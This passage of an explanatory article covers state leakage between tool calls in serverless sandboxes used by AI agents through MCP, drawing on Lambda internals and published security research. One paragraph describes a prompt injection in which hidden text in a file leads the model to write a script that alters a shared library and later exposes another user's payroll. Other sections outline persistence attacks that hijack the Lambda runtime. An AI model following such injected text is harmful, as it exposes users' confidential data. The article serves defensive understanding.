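# State leakage between stateless tool calls in serverless sandboxes for AI agents

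## Tool calls, serverless functions and the promise of statelessness

State leakage between tool calls is a security and reliability problem in the software that AI agents use. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as a search engine, a file converter or a script. Each request to run a tool is a tool call. Developers often build these tools as serverless functions, which are pieces of code that a cloud platform runs on request, on machines the developer does not manage. The platform tends to reuse the environment from one call for the next, even though serverless functions are usually described as "stateless", which suggests that every call starts clean. Files, values in memory and running processes can remain in that environment. Residual state is anything a finished call leaves behind that a later call can read or be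 affected by.

### One tool call, there and back

In a hypothetical example, a company offers a file-analysis tool to many businesses. Alice and Bob work for different ones, so they belong to different tenants. A tenant is a customer or end user whose data the application must keep from the others it serves. Alice asks her AI assistant to total the salaries in a spreadsheet. A minute later, Bob asks his assistant to summarise a list of invoices.

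Both assistants reach the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. In July 2026 its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application that Alice uses. The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is a component that connects the two, and the host creates one for each server it connects to.

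The client first asks the server for its list of tools, and the host makes that list available to the model. When Alice types her request, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this arrangement "model-controlled" and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The client then sends a message like this one, shown without its metadata:

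```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "analyse_file",
            "arguments": {"file_id": "f_3021",
                          "options": {"currency": "EUR"}}}}
```

The MCP server may itself run as a serverless function, or it may run elsewhere and call one. Either way, a tool call usually runs the function once, which is called an invocation. On Lambda, the serverless service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the request arrives as an "event". According to AWS's *Running code with Lambda*, a runtime for the programming language converts the event into a form the code can use and passes it to the handler, the part of the developer's code that receives events. The handler fetches Alice's spreadsheet, adds up the column and returns a number. The server puts that number in a reply, the client passes the reply to the model, and the model writes Alice an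 answer. The handler is then ready for the next event.

A function runs in an execution environment, which is a container or small virtual machine with its memory, processes and temporary disk. If no environment is free, Lambda has to create one, fetch the code and run the set-up steps. This is called a cold start, and AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* gives its duration as anything from under 100 milliseconds to over a second. To avoid the delay, Lambda freezes an environment after a call and keeps it for a while. A call that reuses an environment has a warm start. According to AWS, cold starts typically make up less than 1% of invocations. If each cold start creates one environment, a rate of 1% means that an environment serves a hundred calls on average. Bob's call to a busy tool will therefore almost certainly run in an environment that has already served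 other people, and it may well be the one that has just processed Alice's salaries.

### Two meanings of "stateless"

"Stateless" can mean that developers should not rely on anything surviving from one call to the next. It can also mean that the platform guarantees sequential request isolation, which means that nothing from one invocation can reach the next one in the same environment.

AWS's *Designing Lambda applications* tells developers to assume that an environment exists for a single invocation, and not to count on existing data structures or temporary files. The same guide then explains that Lambda reuses environments where possible, for speed, so the assumption is not literally true. It is still a good rule for writing reliable programs, because a function that never uses leftover data gives the same answer whether or not any exists. But it does little to keep data secret, because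 a developer who takes it literally has no reason to delete Alice's spreadsheet.

Developers on Google Cloud are in the same position. Google Cloud tries to reuse a function's previous environment but does not guarantee it, so developers cannot rely on old state being either present or absent. The documentation of CloudBase, Tencent's platform for serverless applications, gives the example of a function that adds one to a counter and returns the result. The first call returns 1. Later calls may return 2, 3 and so on while the same process serves them, and a cold start sets the count back to 1. CloudBase calls this "state residue" and leaves it to developers to write functions that do not depend on it.

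"Stateless" can describe how a function is written or the environment it runs in, and it is easy to confuse the two. The developer swyx, in *Serverless Functions are Stateful*, traced the confusion to the advice to write stateless functions, which leads people to conclude that the environment is stateless too. Security researchers have also used the word in both senses. Marin, Perino and Di Pietro (2021), in *Serverless Computing*, counted statelessness and short life among the security advantages of serverless functions, since an intruder has to start again and again. That advantage holds only to the extent that the platform discards the environment. They later described reused containers whose temporary directory keeps its contents across calls, and warned that an intruder could use it for long-lasting attacks.

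Some platforms may be exceptions. In a forum thread about the data platform Foundry, *Are static class properties shared across concurrent function invocations in Foundry Functions?*, a respondent states that Foundry's serverless functions share no state between invocations. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a documented guarantee, but serverless functions can in principle work this way.

In MCP, "stateless" means that each request carries everything the server needs to process it, so any server instance can answer. In earlier versions of the protocol, a remote server could issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. This tied the client to the instance that had issued the identifier, according to the project's May 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July version removed the identifier.

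The 2026 MCP standard makes the exchange of messages stateless. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, describes the new behaviour as building a fresh connection for each request and discarding everything when it returns. "Everything" here means the connection, since the process and disk underneath are outside the protocol's scope. A server can therefore follow the standard fully while the function behind it still holds Alice's file.

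The protocol does not forbid applications from keeping state between calls. A shopping server, for instance, can create a basket, return a basket number, and have the model pass that number back in later calls. The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers with user authentication to check on every such call that the caller has a right to the basket. This kind of state is deliberate, has a name and an owner, and appears in the request. Residual state has no name or owner and is absent from the request, so the person who approves Bob's call sees his file number and nothing about Alice.

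According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the removal of protocol sessions, client programs had no consistent definition of a session. Some opened one for every tool call, others for every application launch or page load. For isolating agents, a simpler and more useful definition is a series of tool calls that belong to one agent task or conversation.

### Three boundaries

Cloud platforms can draw boundaries between their own customers, between different functions, and between invocations of one function. Whether Alice's data can reach Bob depends on which of these boundaries lies between them.

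According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, Lambda by default never reuses an environment for another customer, another function or another version of the same function. It does reuse environments between invocations of the same version, and data may then persist for hours. To keep environments apart, AWS combines isolation features of the Linux kernel with microVMs, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines that each have their own kernel. AWS creates these with its Firecracker software. Google Cloud Functions also gives each function an isolated context and a life cycle independent of other functions, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Functions execution environment*.

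These defaults do not separate Alice from Bob. The AWS customer is the company that runs the file-analysis tool, and Lambda treats requests from all of that company's users as events for the same function. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because when AWS assures readers of its Lambda FAQ that their data stays separate from that of "other tenants", it means other AWS customers.

According to the same FAQ, an environment for an Event Function, AWS's current name for the traditional kind of Lambda function, processes one request at a time by default. Lambda sends Bob's call to a different environment if it arrives while Alice's is still running, but the two calls can share one if his arrives after hers has finished. The FAQ also states that "Event Functions isolates each request in its own environment," which a reader could misread, more seriously, as a promise that sequential requests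 are isolated too.

A developer can separate users with a boundary that the platform does enforce. In its best-practice guide, AWS suggests a separate function, or a separate version, for each user when a function depends on changing data that the handler cannot hold in memory. If Alice's company and Bob's had separate functions, no environment would ever serve both. The extra functions add administrative work. AWS re:Post's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a 2025 conference session, notes that an application may have tens of thousands of tenants, each of which would need its own deployment pipeline and permissions. If the tenants share a function instead, the developers must do the clean-up, and the speaker thought that documentation and best practices were no substitute for a boundary that the platform enforces.

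### Leaks of confidentiality and leaks of integrity

Suppose that the file-analysis function looks like this:

```python
settings = {"currency": "USD"}     # runs once, at the cold start

def handler(event, context):
    settings.update(event.get("options", {}))
    download(event["file_id"], "/tmp/input.csv")
    return analyse("/tmp/input.csv", settings)
```

The function contains nothing malicious and would pass a test with a single call. Alice's call writes her spreadsheet to the temporary directory, `/tmp`, and nothing removes it. Normally Bob's download overwrites it. But suppose his download fails, and the `download` routine returns an error code that the developer forgot to check. The function then analyses Alice's file, and Bob receives the total of the salaries in it. This is a confidentiality leak, in which a later call reads data from an earlier one.

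The second fault is a leak of integrity, in which an earlier call changes what a later one does without exposing any secret. Alice asked for euros, and her choice changed `settings`, which lives outside the handler and so survives the call. Bob states no currency, so he should get dollars, as he would on a cold start, but after Alice's call he gets euros. Faults like this are hard to reproduce because the outcome depends on who used the environment before.

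AWS warns about both kinds. In its best-practice guide, it tells developers to keep user data out of the execution environment to avoid leaks, and on its page on isolation technologies, it adds that stored state may change between invocations. SonarSource, which makes code-checking software, covers both in one rule about forgotten temporary files. These files can expose sensitive data to unrelated calls, or leave stale data that makes those calls behave incorrectly. They can also fill the disk until later calls fail.

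Integrity leaks are familiar to people who design tools for agents. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, describes a tool that selects an environment, such as "production" or "staging", and a second tool that reads the logs of the current environment. If two calls select different environments, the log reader uses the later selection. Sending each client to a fixed server does not help, because the race exists even on a single machine. He proposes making the environment an explicit argument of the call, where an audit log or an approval prompt can show it. This would fix the currency fault if the function also kept the value inside the handler, but it would not help with the spreadsheet, which no one meant to keep.

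The two kinds of leak also harm different people. Alice is the victim if Bob reads a file left over from her earlier call, while Bob is the victim if her call altered something that his call uses. He may get a wrong answer, but the alteration could also make the function send a copy of every later file, including his invoices, to an outside address. An integrity leak can therefore expose data that did not exist when the leak began.

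### When reuse is harmless

Most reuse is harmless, and AWS recommends it. Its best-practice guide advises developers to open database connections outside the handler and cache fixed files in `/tmp` so that later calls start faster. Marin and colleagues explained that platforms gave up the original idea of a fresh container for every call because most functions run so briefly that starting the container could take as long as running the function.

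A function can safely download a machine-learning model once and keep it for later calls if every user needs it and no call can modify it. Reuse is also fairly safe when the same user calls trusted code twice. If Alice's second call can read the spreadsheet from her first, she learns nothing new, and the code does only what its developer wrote. She may still get a wrong result, such as euros instead of dollars, but no one gains unauthorized access.

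Bob's arrival removes the first condition, and the second can fail even if Alice is the only user. Some analysis tools run scripts written by the model, which may have been reading a stranger's file. Prompt injection is text in a file, page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, Alice might analyse a supplier's price list containing a hidden sentence that leads the model to write a script, which then alters a library in the environment. When she submits the payroll an hour later, the altered library may process the salaries, even though both requests are legitimate and come from the same user. The library would run with the function's execution role, the set of cloud permissions the function holds while it runs. If that role covers the storage where the company keeps every customer's uploads, the library could also reach Bob's invoices, even if he never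 shares an environment with Alice.

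## What a finished call leaves behind (2014–2018)

On 9 December 2014, while AWS Lambda was still in preview, the developer Eric Hammond showed that files can survive from one call to the next. He had written a small tool that sent shell commands to a Lambda function and printed the output. In Alestic's *Persistence Of The AWS Lambda Environment Between Function Invocations*, he described making three calls within thirty seconds. Each call added a letter and the time to `/tmp/run.log`, then printed the whole file. The first call printed one line, the second two and the third three, so all of them had run in the same environment.

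Hammond thought this could help developers who wanted a cache and hurt those whose code expected a fresh start. He warned that AWS might one day clear `/tmp` after each run, but it has not done so.

AWS confirmed the behaviour during the preview. In *Understanding Container Reuse in AWS Lambda*, Tim Wagner of AWS explained that Lambda may reuse a container if the code has not changed and not too much time has passed. Files in `/tmp` would still be there, as would any background programs the earlier call had started. Wagner thought these programs could be "really convenient", since a developer would not have to start them again.

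### From initialisation to shutdown

AWS now divides the life of an environment into Init, Invoke and Shutdown phases. Lambda freezes the environment between calls and thaws it for the next one.

In the Init phase, Lambda starts the runtime and runs the code outside the handler, which usually loads libraries, creates global variables and opens database connections. Lambda also starts any extensions, which are helper programs that run beside the function and share its permissions and credentials. The environment doesn't contain any user's data yet, and `/tmp` is empty, with 512 MB to 10 GB of space.

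Alice's call begins the Invoke phase. The handler runs in the process that Lambda started during Init, and according to AWS, the same process handles all later calls in that environment. The handler's local variables disappear when it returns. A global variable keeps whatever Alice's call put there, and her spreadsheet stays in `/tmp`. A database connection stays open, possibly with settings that her call applied.

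The freeze begins once the runtime and all extensions have reported that they are finished. It leaves global variables and files unchanged and stops background programs mid-task. Network connections can break because the computer at the other end is not frozen. *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* (2025) notes that a remote server may close a connection when it stops receiving keep-alive signals. According to AWS, Lambda also purges idle connections over time, and a function that tries to use a purged connection gets an error.

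Bob's call thaws the environment. Lambda does not rerun the initialisation code, so the global variables are as Alice's call left them. Background programs also resume where they stopped, which can cause a less obvious leak. Suppose Alice's call starts to upload `/tmp/input.csv` to her company's storage but returns before the upload has begun to read the file. The upload resumes during Bob's call, and if Bob's download has already replaced the file, his invoices go to Alice's company. Google Cloud's *Functions best practices* warns of the same kind of interference on its own platform and says the resulting errors are hard to diagnose.

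If a call crashes or times out, Lambda resets the environment by shutting down the runtime and running the Init phase again before the next call. The function gets a new process and new global variables, but the reset does not clear `/tmp`, so Alice's spreadsheet is still on the disk. A developer who sees the initialisation code run again might reasonably mistake the environment for a new one.

Shutdown ends the environment and everything in it. Lambda gives a function without extensions no time to run shutdown code, and gives one with external extensions up to two seconds before killing the remaining processes. Clean-up left until shutdown may therefore never run, and if it did, it would come after Bob's call.

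### Credentials and background programs

AWS's *Using source function ARN to control function access behavior* explains that Lambda obtains temporary credentials by assuming the function's execution role and makes them available in environment variables. These credentials belong to the function, so Alice's and Bob's calls both use them. A respondent in the forum thread *is it possible for Lambda's assumed temporary credentials to expire* did not believe the credentials would expire while an environment was active.

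Credentials that a call obtains for one tenant are more dangerous to keep. A careful developer might have each call assume a narrower role that can open only the caller's files. If the code stores those credentials outside the handler, Bob's call can start with Alice's permissions. *PowerShell Assume Role Credentials Presists in subsequent execution* describes a similar problem, in which a second call used the role that the first had assumed. When the developer set the credentials to null after each run, later calls picked up the null values instead.

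Background programs behave differently on other platforms. In May 2025, *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* measured how much processor time idle environments receive. Lambda gave them none, Google gave them about a hundredth of a virtual processor, and Azure Functions let them run as usual. The paper exploited this on Azure with a short request that started a background task, which kept running after the response was sent. A later request could collect the result. The paper focused on price, because Azure did not bill for the work between requests. The same behavior affects isolation, because a program left over from Alice's call may run when no call is in progress and no one expects the function to be active.

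Files also behave differently on Cloud Run, the Google service that now runs Google's functions. According to Google Cloud, each container has a writable file system that exists only in memory. A call can leave files almost anywhere except in most parts of a few system directories, whereas Lambda allows writes only to `/tmp`. The files count towards the memory of the instance (Google's term for an execution environment) and disappear when it stops. If leftover files use up all the memory, Google terminates the instance, which ends the leak and any requests still in progress.

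What a call leaves behind also depends on the programming language. On Google's platform, the PHP runtime does not preserve variables between calls, but files can persist. Google's sample code for PHP therefore uses a temporary file to store a value that later calls need.

### The leak in a few lines of code

Suppose that the file-analysis tool also has a function that returns the row with the largest amount:

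```python
rows = []                       # runs once, in the Init phase

def handler(event, context):
    rows.extend(read_rows(event["file_id"]))
    return max(rows, key=lambda row: row["amount"])
```

The developer should have created the list inside the handler. On a cold start the list is empty and the answer is correct. Alice's call then adds her payroll to the list. If Bob's call runs in the same environment, it adds his invoices to the same list and returns the largest row. Even if every download succeeds, Bob may ask for his biggest invoice and receive the name and salary of the best-paid person at Alice's company.

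The second example uses a fixed file name:

```python
PATH = "/tmp/input.csv"

def handler(event, context):
    if not os.path.exists(PATH):        # meant to avoid a second download
        download(event["file_id"], PATH)
    return total(PATH)
```

AWS suggests checking in code whether `/tmp` already contains the data a function needs. The check in this example is too weak because it accepts any file with the right name, regardless of whose it is. If Alice's call was the first in the environment, every later call there returns the total of her salaries until the environment ends. Google's PHP sample has the same structure but is safe because its file holds the same value for every caller.

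A crash would fix the first function, because the reset would empty the list, but it would not fix the second on Lambda.

*A Language-based Serverless Function Accelerator* (Herbert and Guha, 2019) cites temporary files as one reason a platform cannot safely reuse one function's idle container for another. The same reasoning applies when two tenants share a function.

### When a warm start gives the same answer as a cold one

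*Formal Foundations of Serverless Computing* (Jangda, Pinckney and colleagues, 2019) observes that it is easy to write a function that gives wrong results or leaks confidential data when a platform reuses it. The paper models serverless platforms mathematically and works out when a developer can ignore reuse.

In the model, a function *f* has an internal state σ, and a new instance begins in the state init(*f*). After a response, the instance becomes idle but keeps its state, and the platform may give it another request. Reuse is safe, in the researchers' sense, if the developer can define an equivalence relation *R* between states that meets three conditions:

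1. If two equivalent states receive the same request, the resulting states are equivalent.
2. If two equivalent states each take one step of the program, they produce the same visible output, if any, and the resulting states are equivalent.
3. After every response, the new state σ′ is equivalent to a fresh one, so that (σ′, init(*f*)) ∈ *R*.

Jangda and colleagues proved that a programmer can reason about such a function as if it handled one request at a time, with no warm starts. The `rows` function fails the test because its used state and fresh state cannot be equivalent. With Alice's payroll in the list, Bob's request can produce a different answer from the one a new instance would give.

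One of the researchers' own examples passes. It is a login function that keeps correct passwords in a global variable, so that it does not have to query the database each time. The cache is empty after a cold start and may be full on a warm one, but the answers are the same as long as every entry agrees with the database. (The example assumes that passwords never change.)

The login function also shows that the condition does not guarantee secrecy, because the function meets all three requirements while other people's passwords accumulate in its memory. This may be acceptable if only the developer's code ever runs in the environment, but not if an attacker manages to run code there. Whether a function meets the condition also depends on what the developer counts as state. For a JavaScript function, the researchers gave the example of the JavaScript virtual machine's state. For the condition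 to rule out the leak through `/tmp`, the developer has to count the disk as state too.

### How long environments live

State left in memory or on local disk lasts only as long as its environment, which on Lambda can be hours. According to AWS, Lambda ends environments every few hours for updates and maintenance, even if they are in constant use. More exact figures come only from outside measurements.

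Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms*, studied AWS Lambda, Azure Functions and Google Cloud Functions, mostly between July and December 2017, launching more than 50,000 function instances. They used residual state to tell the instances apart, which was essentially Hammond's test on a much larger scale. Their test function looked for a file named InstanceID on the local disk. If the file was missing, the environment was new, and the function created the file with a random 16-character string in it. If the file existed, the environment had been used before, and the string identified it.

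To measure lifetimes, Wang and colleagues called functions every 5, 30 or 60 seconds for at least a week and recorded when they first and last saw each identifier. The median lifetime on Lambda was 6.2 hours, long enough for an environment called every five seconds to serve nearly 4,500 calls. To measure how long idle environments last, they called a function twice and varied the delay from one minute to two hours until they found the delay after which the second call got a new environment.

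Two later studies repeated parts of this work. Xebia's *TIL that AWS Lambda terminates instances preemptively* reports a 2020 experiment that sent regular requests to Lambda functions in three regions for up to a week. In 2025, *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* measured only idle environments, with 100 data points for each length of delay.

| Study and period | Platform | How long an idle environment survived | How long an environment in regular use lived |
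|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | AWS Lambda | Usually up to 27 minutes | Median 6.2 hours, maximum 8.3 hours |
| | Google | Over 2 hours in 18% of tests | With a call every 5 seconds, mostly 3–31 minutes (128 MB of memory) or 19–580 minutes (2,048 MB) |
| | Azure | 22 minutes to over 2 hours | Much longer than on the other two |
| Xebia, 2020 | AWS Lambda | 10–15 minutes | About 2 hours on average |
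| *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms*, 2025 | AWS Lambda | 5–6 minutes | Not measured |
| | Google | About 15 minutes | Not measured |
| | Azure | 2–6 minutes, or about 12 after scaling up to three instances | Not measured |

The averages from Xebia's experiment exclude three environments in the Irish region that ran for 48 hours. A developer therefore can't be certain that Alice's file is gone after two hours, or even eight.

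On all three platforms, idle environments survived for less time in 2025 than in 2017. This helps a tool that people use a few times a day but makes little difference to a busy one, whose environments are rarely idle for long. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (2026) used real traffic records to calculate how often a call would arrive soon enough after the previous one to get a warm start. In the IBM data, 80% of calls would get a warm start even if the platform kept idle environments for only a tenth of a second, and more than 99.5% would if it kept them for one second.

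Google's documentation is consistent with the 2025 measurement. Cloud Run keeps an idle instance for at most 15 minutes unless the developer has set a minimum number of instances, which Google recommends for applications that must respond quickly. The limit doesn't apply to instances kept ready by this setting, so residual state in them may last longer. When Cloud Run shuts an instance down, it sends a warning signal and normally allows ten seconds before it kills the processes.

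A developer can also make Lambda replace old environments by changing the function's code. In 2017 the change did not take effect immediately. When Wang and colleagues updated a function and immediately sent it a single request, the old version handled it in 1% to 4% of tests. With 50 simultaneous requests, at least one reached an outdated version in 80% of tests. The problem disappeared if they waited six seconds after the update.

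### The odds of reuse

Suppose that a function has ten environments and that Alice's payroll remains in one of them. Suppose also that all ten stay alive and that the platform sends each call to one of them at random, with equal probability. A single later call then has a 10% chance of reaching Alice's environment and a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one of the next 20 calls reaches it is

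1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or about 88%.

With *n* environments and *k* later calls, the chance that at least one lands in the same environment as the first call is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*. With ten environments, seven later calls make this more likely than not, and 44 bring the chance to 99%. Bob's agent alone could make 20 calls while working through a folder of invoices.

Real routing is not uniform. If the platform used the environments in strict rotation, one of the next ten calls would reach Alice's. If it reused the most recently finished environment first, the next call could reach hers. Jangda and colleagues noted that two requests from the same source are not guaranteed to reach the same instance, so a developer cannot count on keeping Alice and Bob apart or on bringing Alice back to her own data.

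The number of environments also changes. Wang and colleagues found that when all the functions on a host machine were idle, Lambda shut down about half of each function's environments every five minutes until two or three were left. Ten would shrink to three in about ten minutes. Alice's environment may be among those shut down. If it is one of the three that remain, and calls go to them at random, each new call has a one in three chance of reaching it.

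Whether a call that reaches the environment leaks data depends on the code. In the function with the weak file check, every such call returns the total of Alice's salaries. The version in the previous section, which downloads a new file each time, leaks only if a download fails without anyone noticing. Such failures may be rare for any one user but common across the service. If a tool handles 100,000 calls a day, 99% of them are warm starts, and one download in a thousand fails, about 99 calls a day will analyse a file from an earlier call. Some of those files will belong to the customer making the call, and the rest to other customers. Adding more environments would hardly help, because nearly every warm environment contains somebody's file.

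## How one compromised call can reach later ones (2019–2021)

A forgotten file leaks only if a later call happens to read it, but an attacker's code, once running in an execution environment, can stay there and copy the data of every later call. In 2018, AWS and Google each released software that makes it much harder to break out of an environment, but neither product separates successive calls inside the same environment.

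### Stronger walls around each function

When AWS first built Lambda, it gave each customer separate virtual machines and used Linux containers to keep that customer's functions apart. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why AWS was unhappy with containers. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and the code inside them sends requests, known as system calls, directly to it. A bug in the kernel can therefore let code escape its container. The platform can block risky system calls, but this stops some ordinary programs from working.

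Firecracker puts each environment in a microVM, and the rest of the system treats that microVM's kernel as untrusted. Processor features, the host's virtualisation code and Firecracker itself isolate the microVM from the host machine. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, which often does the same job. A microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead, so one machine can run hundreds or thousands of them.

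Agache and colleagues report that under Firecracker, both the microVM and the process inside it still serve many calls in a row. AWS moved its customers from containers to Firecracker "with no change in behavior", so a function that leaked data between calls before the move would have kept leaking it afterwards.

The reason was speed. Even 125 milliseconds was too long when a user was waiting, so Lambda kept a small pool of pre-started microVMs. The researchers' rule is that the platform needs one spare microVM for every eight it creates per second. Lambda was handling trillions of calls a month, and one trillion a month is about 386,000 per second. At that rate, creating a new microVM for every call would have required about 48,000 spares at any moment, and Lambda would still have had to load each function's code.

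Google developed gVisor to address the risk of containers sharing the host's kernel. *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime* (Lacasse, 2018) presented it as lighter than a virtual machine. gVisor places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the application and the host. This kernel handles the application's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, an application can still do most of what it could in a normal container, including reading and writing the container's files and making network connections.

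gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts something as an escape only if it affects the host beyond the sandbox. If Alice's and Bob's calls run in the same sandbox, Bob's call can read Alice's payroll file without an escape. From outside the sandbox, the two calls look like one application reading its own file.

### The process that fetches the events

Krug (2017), in *Hacking Severless Runtimes*, had already asked where an attacker could keep code on Lambda, and for how long. In 2019 Yuval Avrahami of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked out how code from one call could take control of the next. He took apart the Python 3.7 version of Lambda and found that an event travels as follows:

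1. A process outside the environment passes the event to a control process inside it.
2. The control process makes the event available through a small web server that runs inside the environment. AWS calls this interface the Runtime API.
3. The runtime, which is the program that runs Python code on Lambda, requests the event and calls the developer's handler.
4. The runtime returns the handler's response through the same interface and requests the next event.

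The runtime loads the developer's code as a module and calls the handler within its own process. The handler therefore has the same privileges as the runtime, and an attacker who takes over the handler also controls the loop that fetches the next event.

Avrahami tested this on his own function, which used an outdated library for reading YAML, a text format for data. The library had a known flaw that let a specially prepared file run code. He used the flaw to replace the runtime with a modified copy. Lambda was still waiting for a response to the call that had brought the copy in, so the copy answered that call first and then fetched events as the original had. It leaked confidential data by sending each event to an outside server before passing it to the real handler, and it altered what later users received by adding a short message to each response.

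Suppose an intruder does the same to the file-analysis tool. Alice uploads her payroll an hour later and gets the correct total, so she has no reason to suspect anything. The residual state here is the intruder's running program. Deleting temporary files and keeping variables inside the handler would prevent the accidental leaks but would not remove that program.

For applications with the strictest requirements, AWS's *Operating Lambda* suggests that developers write their own code to encrypt and wipe memory before the function exits. This has the same weakness, because an intruder who controls the process can skip that code. Code signing doesn't help either. Lambda can check at deployment that a trusted source signed the developer's code, but the intruder's code arrives later, in an event.

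### What the attacker needs, and what ends the attack

Avrahami's attack has three limits. The attacker needs a flaw in the function's code or in a library it uses. The attacker sees only the calls that reach the compromised environment, and when several calls arrive at once, Lambda sends some of them to other environments. The attacker loses access when Lambda retires the environment, which in Avrahami's experience happened after 10 to 15 idle minutes.

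He pointed out that a skilled attacker could stretch the last two limits by sending regular requests to keep an environment alive and by taking over several at once. If an intruder holds three of a function's ten environments and calls go to them at random, they see about 30% of the traffic, and an agent that makes 20 calls has a 99.9% chance of exposing at least one. Regular requests can keep an environment alive for at most 12 hours, according to Agache and colleagues, although Xebia found a few exceptions in its experiment.

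Unit 42 returned to the subject in 2020 and was more optimistic about the defenders' position. Attackers usually want a lasting hold on a system so they can stay after its owner fixes the original flaw. On Lambda, the fix removes them, because a new version of the function runs in new environments. AWS says the changeover typically takes less than a minute. The regular requests also make the attack easier to notice. But a thief may not need a lasting hold, since a busy environment can serve thousands of calls in a few hours. Until the developer fixes the flaw, the thief can also break in again.

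Avrahami studied only the Python runtime in detail. He found the Node.js and Ruby versions almost identical, while Go, Java and .NET had their own designs. He expected the attack to work on most of them because they all gave the developer's code the same privileges as the runtime. The problem may extend beyond AWS. In *is persistency on serverless even possible*, the announcement of a talk given at several conferences in 2022, SecuRing promised to intercept data in real time on both Lambda and Google Cloud Functions.

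### Permissions do not cover data that arrives later

Avrahami considered a function that checks incoming records and writes them to a database. Its execution role lets it add records but not read them, so an intruder cannot use the function to see existing records. But the function still receives new records in later events, which requires no database permission.

Hillel Solow, who worked on serverless security at Check Point, made the same point with a function that lets customers update their payment details. The function can only insert rows into a table, so an attacker can do little to the table beyond adding false rows. Even with this permission working as intended, attack code that stays in the environment can copy each card number before the function stores it, and can keep doing so for hours or even days.

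Blocking outbound network traffic would stop the function from sending those numbers to an outside server, but the function could still leak them in its responses. *The week users extracted our AWS credentials* (Wochinger, 2026) raises this problem at Langfuse, whose software monitors AI applications and lets customers score the results with their own code. If a customer's code could read another tenant's data, it could hide that data in the scores and comments it is supposed to return.

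### When running strangers' code is the product

Praetorian's *Exploiting Lambda Functions for Fun and Profit* (2024) describes a security test of a service that scanned customers' GitHub projects. A scan could include building the project on Lambda, and a build can run scripts that come with the project. An attacker could therefore run code there without exploiting an outdated library.

The developers chose Lambda because they expected malicious scripts, and they gave the function only the permissions it needed. The only valuable secret in each call was an access token for the GitHub account of the user who had started the scan, so they reasoned that malicious users could steal only their own tokens.

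This reasoning had two gaps. The service also built code from pull requests, which are changes that any GitHub user could propose to a project, so a stranger's code could run in a call whose event contained the project owner's token. The code could also outlast its call, request later events from the Runtime API and collect other customers' tokens. Each token allowed its holder to read and change all of the owner's public and private projects.

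An attacker could also use a token stolen inside one function to run code in another, without breaking the isolation between them. The service built different programming languages in different Lambda environments, so an attacker who used the token to alter a project in another language could run code in the environment that built it.

Praetorian found these problems during a test and reported no theft by real attackers. It advised the company to stop building pull requests, block all unnecessary outbound traffic and consider running builds in a second sandbox inside the function. This inner sandbox would have no access to the Runtime API or the memory that holds the event. It would separate the customer's code from the runtime, which Lambda does not do, but the developers would still have to clear it between builds.

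### Who is responsible

Avrahami stressed that his attack was not a vulnerability in AWS. This view reflects the division of duties in AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model*, under which AWS secures the infrastructure, operating system and application platform, while the customer secures its own code and permissions. The attack begins with a flaw in the customer's code and never leaves that customer's environment, so it crosses no boundary that AWS has promised to enforce. AWS also tells customers that it reuses environments.

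This is a good argument about who should replace the faulty YAML library, but it is less convincing about what happens after an attacker exploits it, because AWS designed the standard runtimes so that one flaw in a handler exposes every later event. Customers can write their own runtime with stronger separation, since AWS publishes the interface, but that is a lot to ask of developers who chose Lambda to avoid such work.

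Avrahami thought AWS could run the handler in a separate process or with fewer privileges, though he expected most such changes to slow Lambda down. He recommended one change he considered easy, a Linux setting that prevents one process from reading another's memory. This setting would block a variant of the attack for flaws that run the intruder's code in a separate process, but not the main attack, in which the intruder is already inside the runtime's process.

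### What still holds in 2026

The design that Avrahami described is still largely in place. As of December 2026, AWS's *Using the Lambda runtime API* documents the API version dated June 2018, in which the runtime requests an event, returns a response and requests the next one. AWS also still describes a single process handling successive calls.

Lambda has added an identifier for each attempt to run a call. The runtime can return it with the response, and Lambda rejects the response if the identifier is wrong. This may catch a response that belongs to a different attempt, but it does little against an intruder, because the check is optional and the identifier arrives with the event, where code that controls the runtime can read it.

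Defenders can also use the Runtime API. In *Enhancing runtime security and governance with the AWS Lambda Runtime API proxy*, Aleksandrov and Pandey describe a security program that sits between the runtime and the API and inspects events and responses without changing the function's code. The program could block a suspicious file before the handler opens it. However, it runs as an extension inside the same environment as the function it guards.

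AWS's advice has changed more than the runtime has. AWS now directs customers who want to run untrusted code to a separate product, Lambda MicroVMs. Some companies still run such code on ordinary Lambda functions, and two cases from 2026 show how important the execution role is.

The first is Zapier, which automates work between online services and lets users add their own code. Its software deleted the function's AWS credentials from the environment variables before a user's code ran. According to Token Security's *Zapocalypse* (2026), researchers escaped from Zapier's sandbox into the Lambda environment and recovered the credentials from the process's memory, because deleting a variable does not erase its data from memory. The credentials belonged to a role named `allow_nothing_role`, which let the researchers read 1,111 collections of Zapier's internal software images. Zapier fixed the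 problems, and the researchers knew of no real attack.

At Langfuse, users also extracted the function's credentials, and someone tried to use them from outside. The function's role could only write logs, so AWS refused every request. This protected the rest of Langfuse's account, but Wochinger did not rely on it to keep customers apart. He called a warm environment shared by different tenants' untrusted code "a data leak waiting to happen", and Langfuse configured Lambda to keep a separate set of environments for each customer project.

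## Resetting or replacing the environment after each call (2020–2025)

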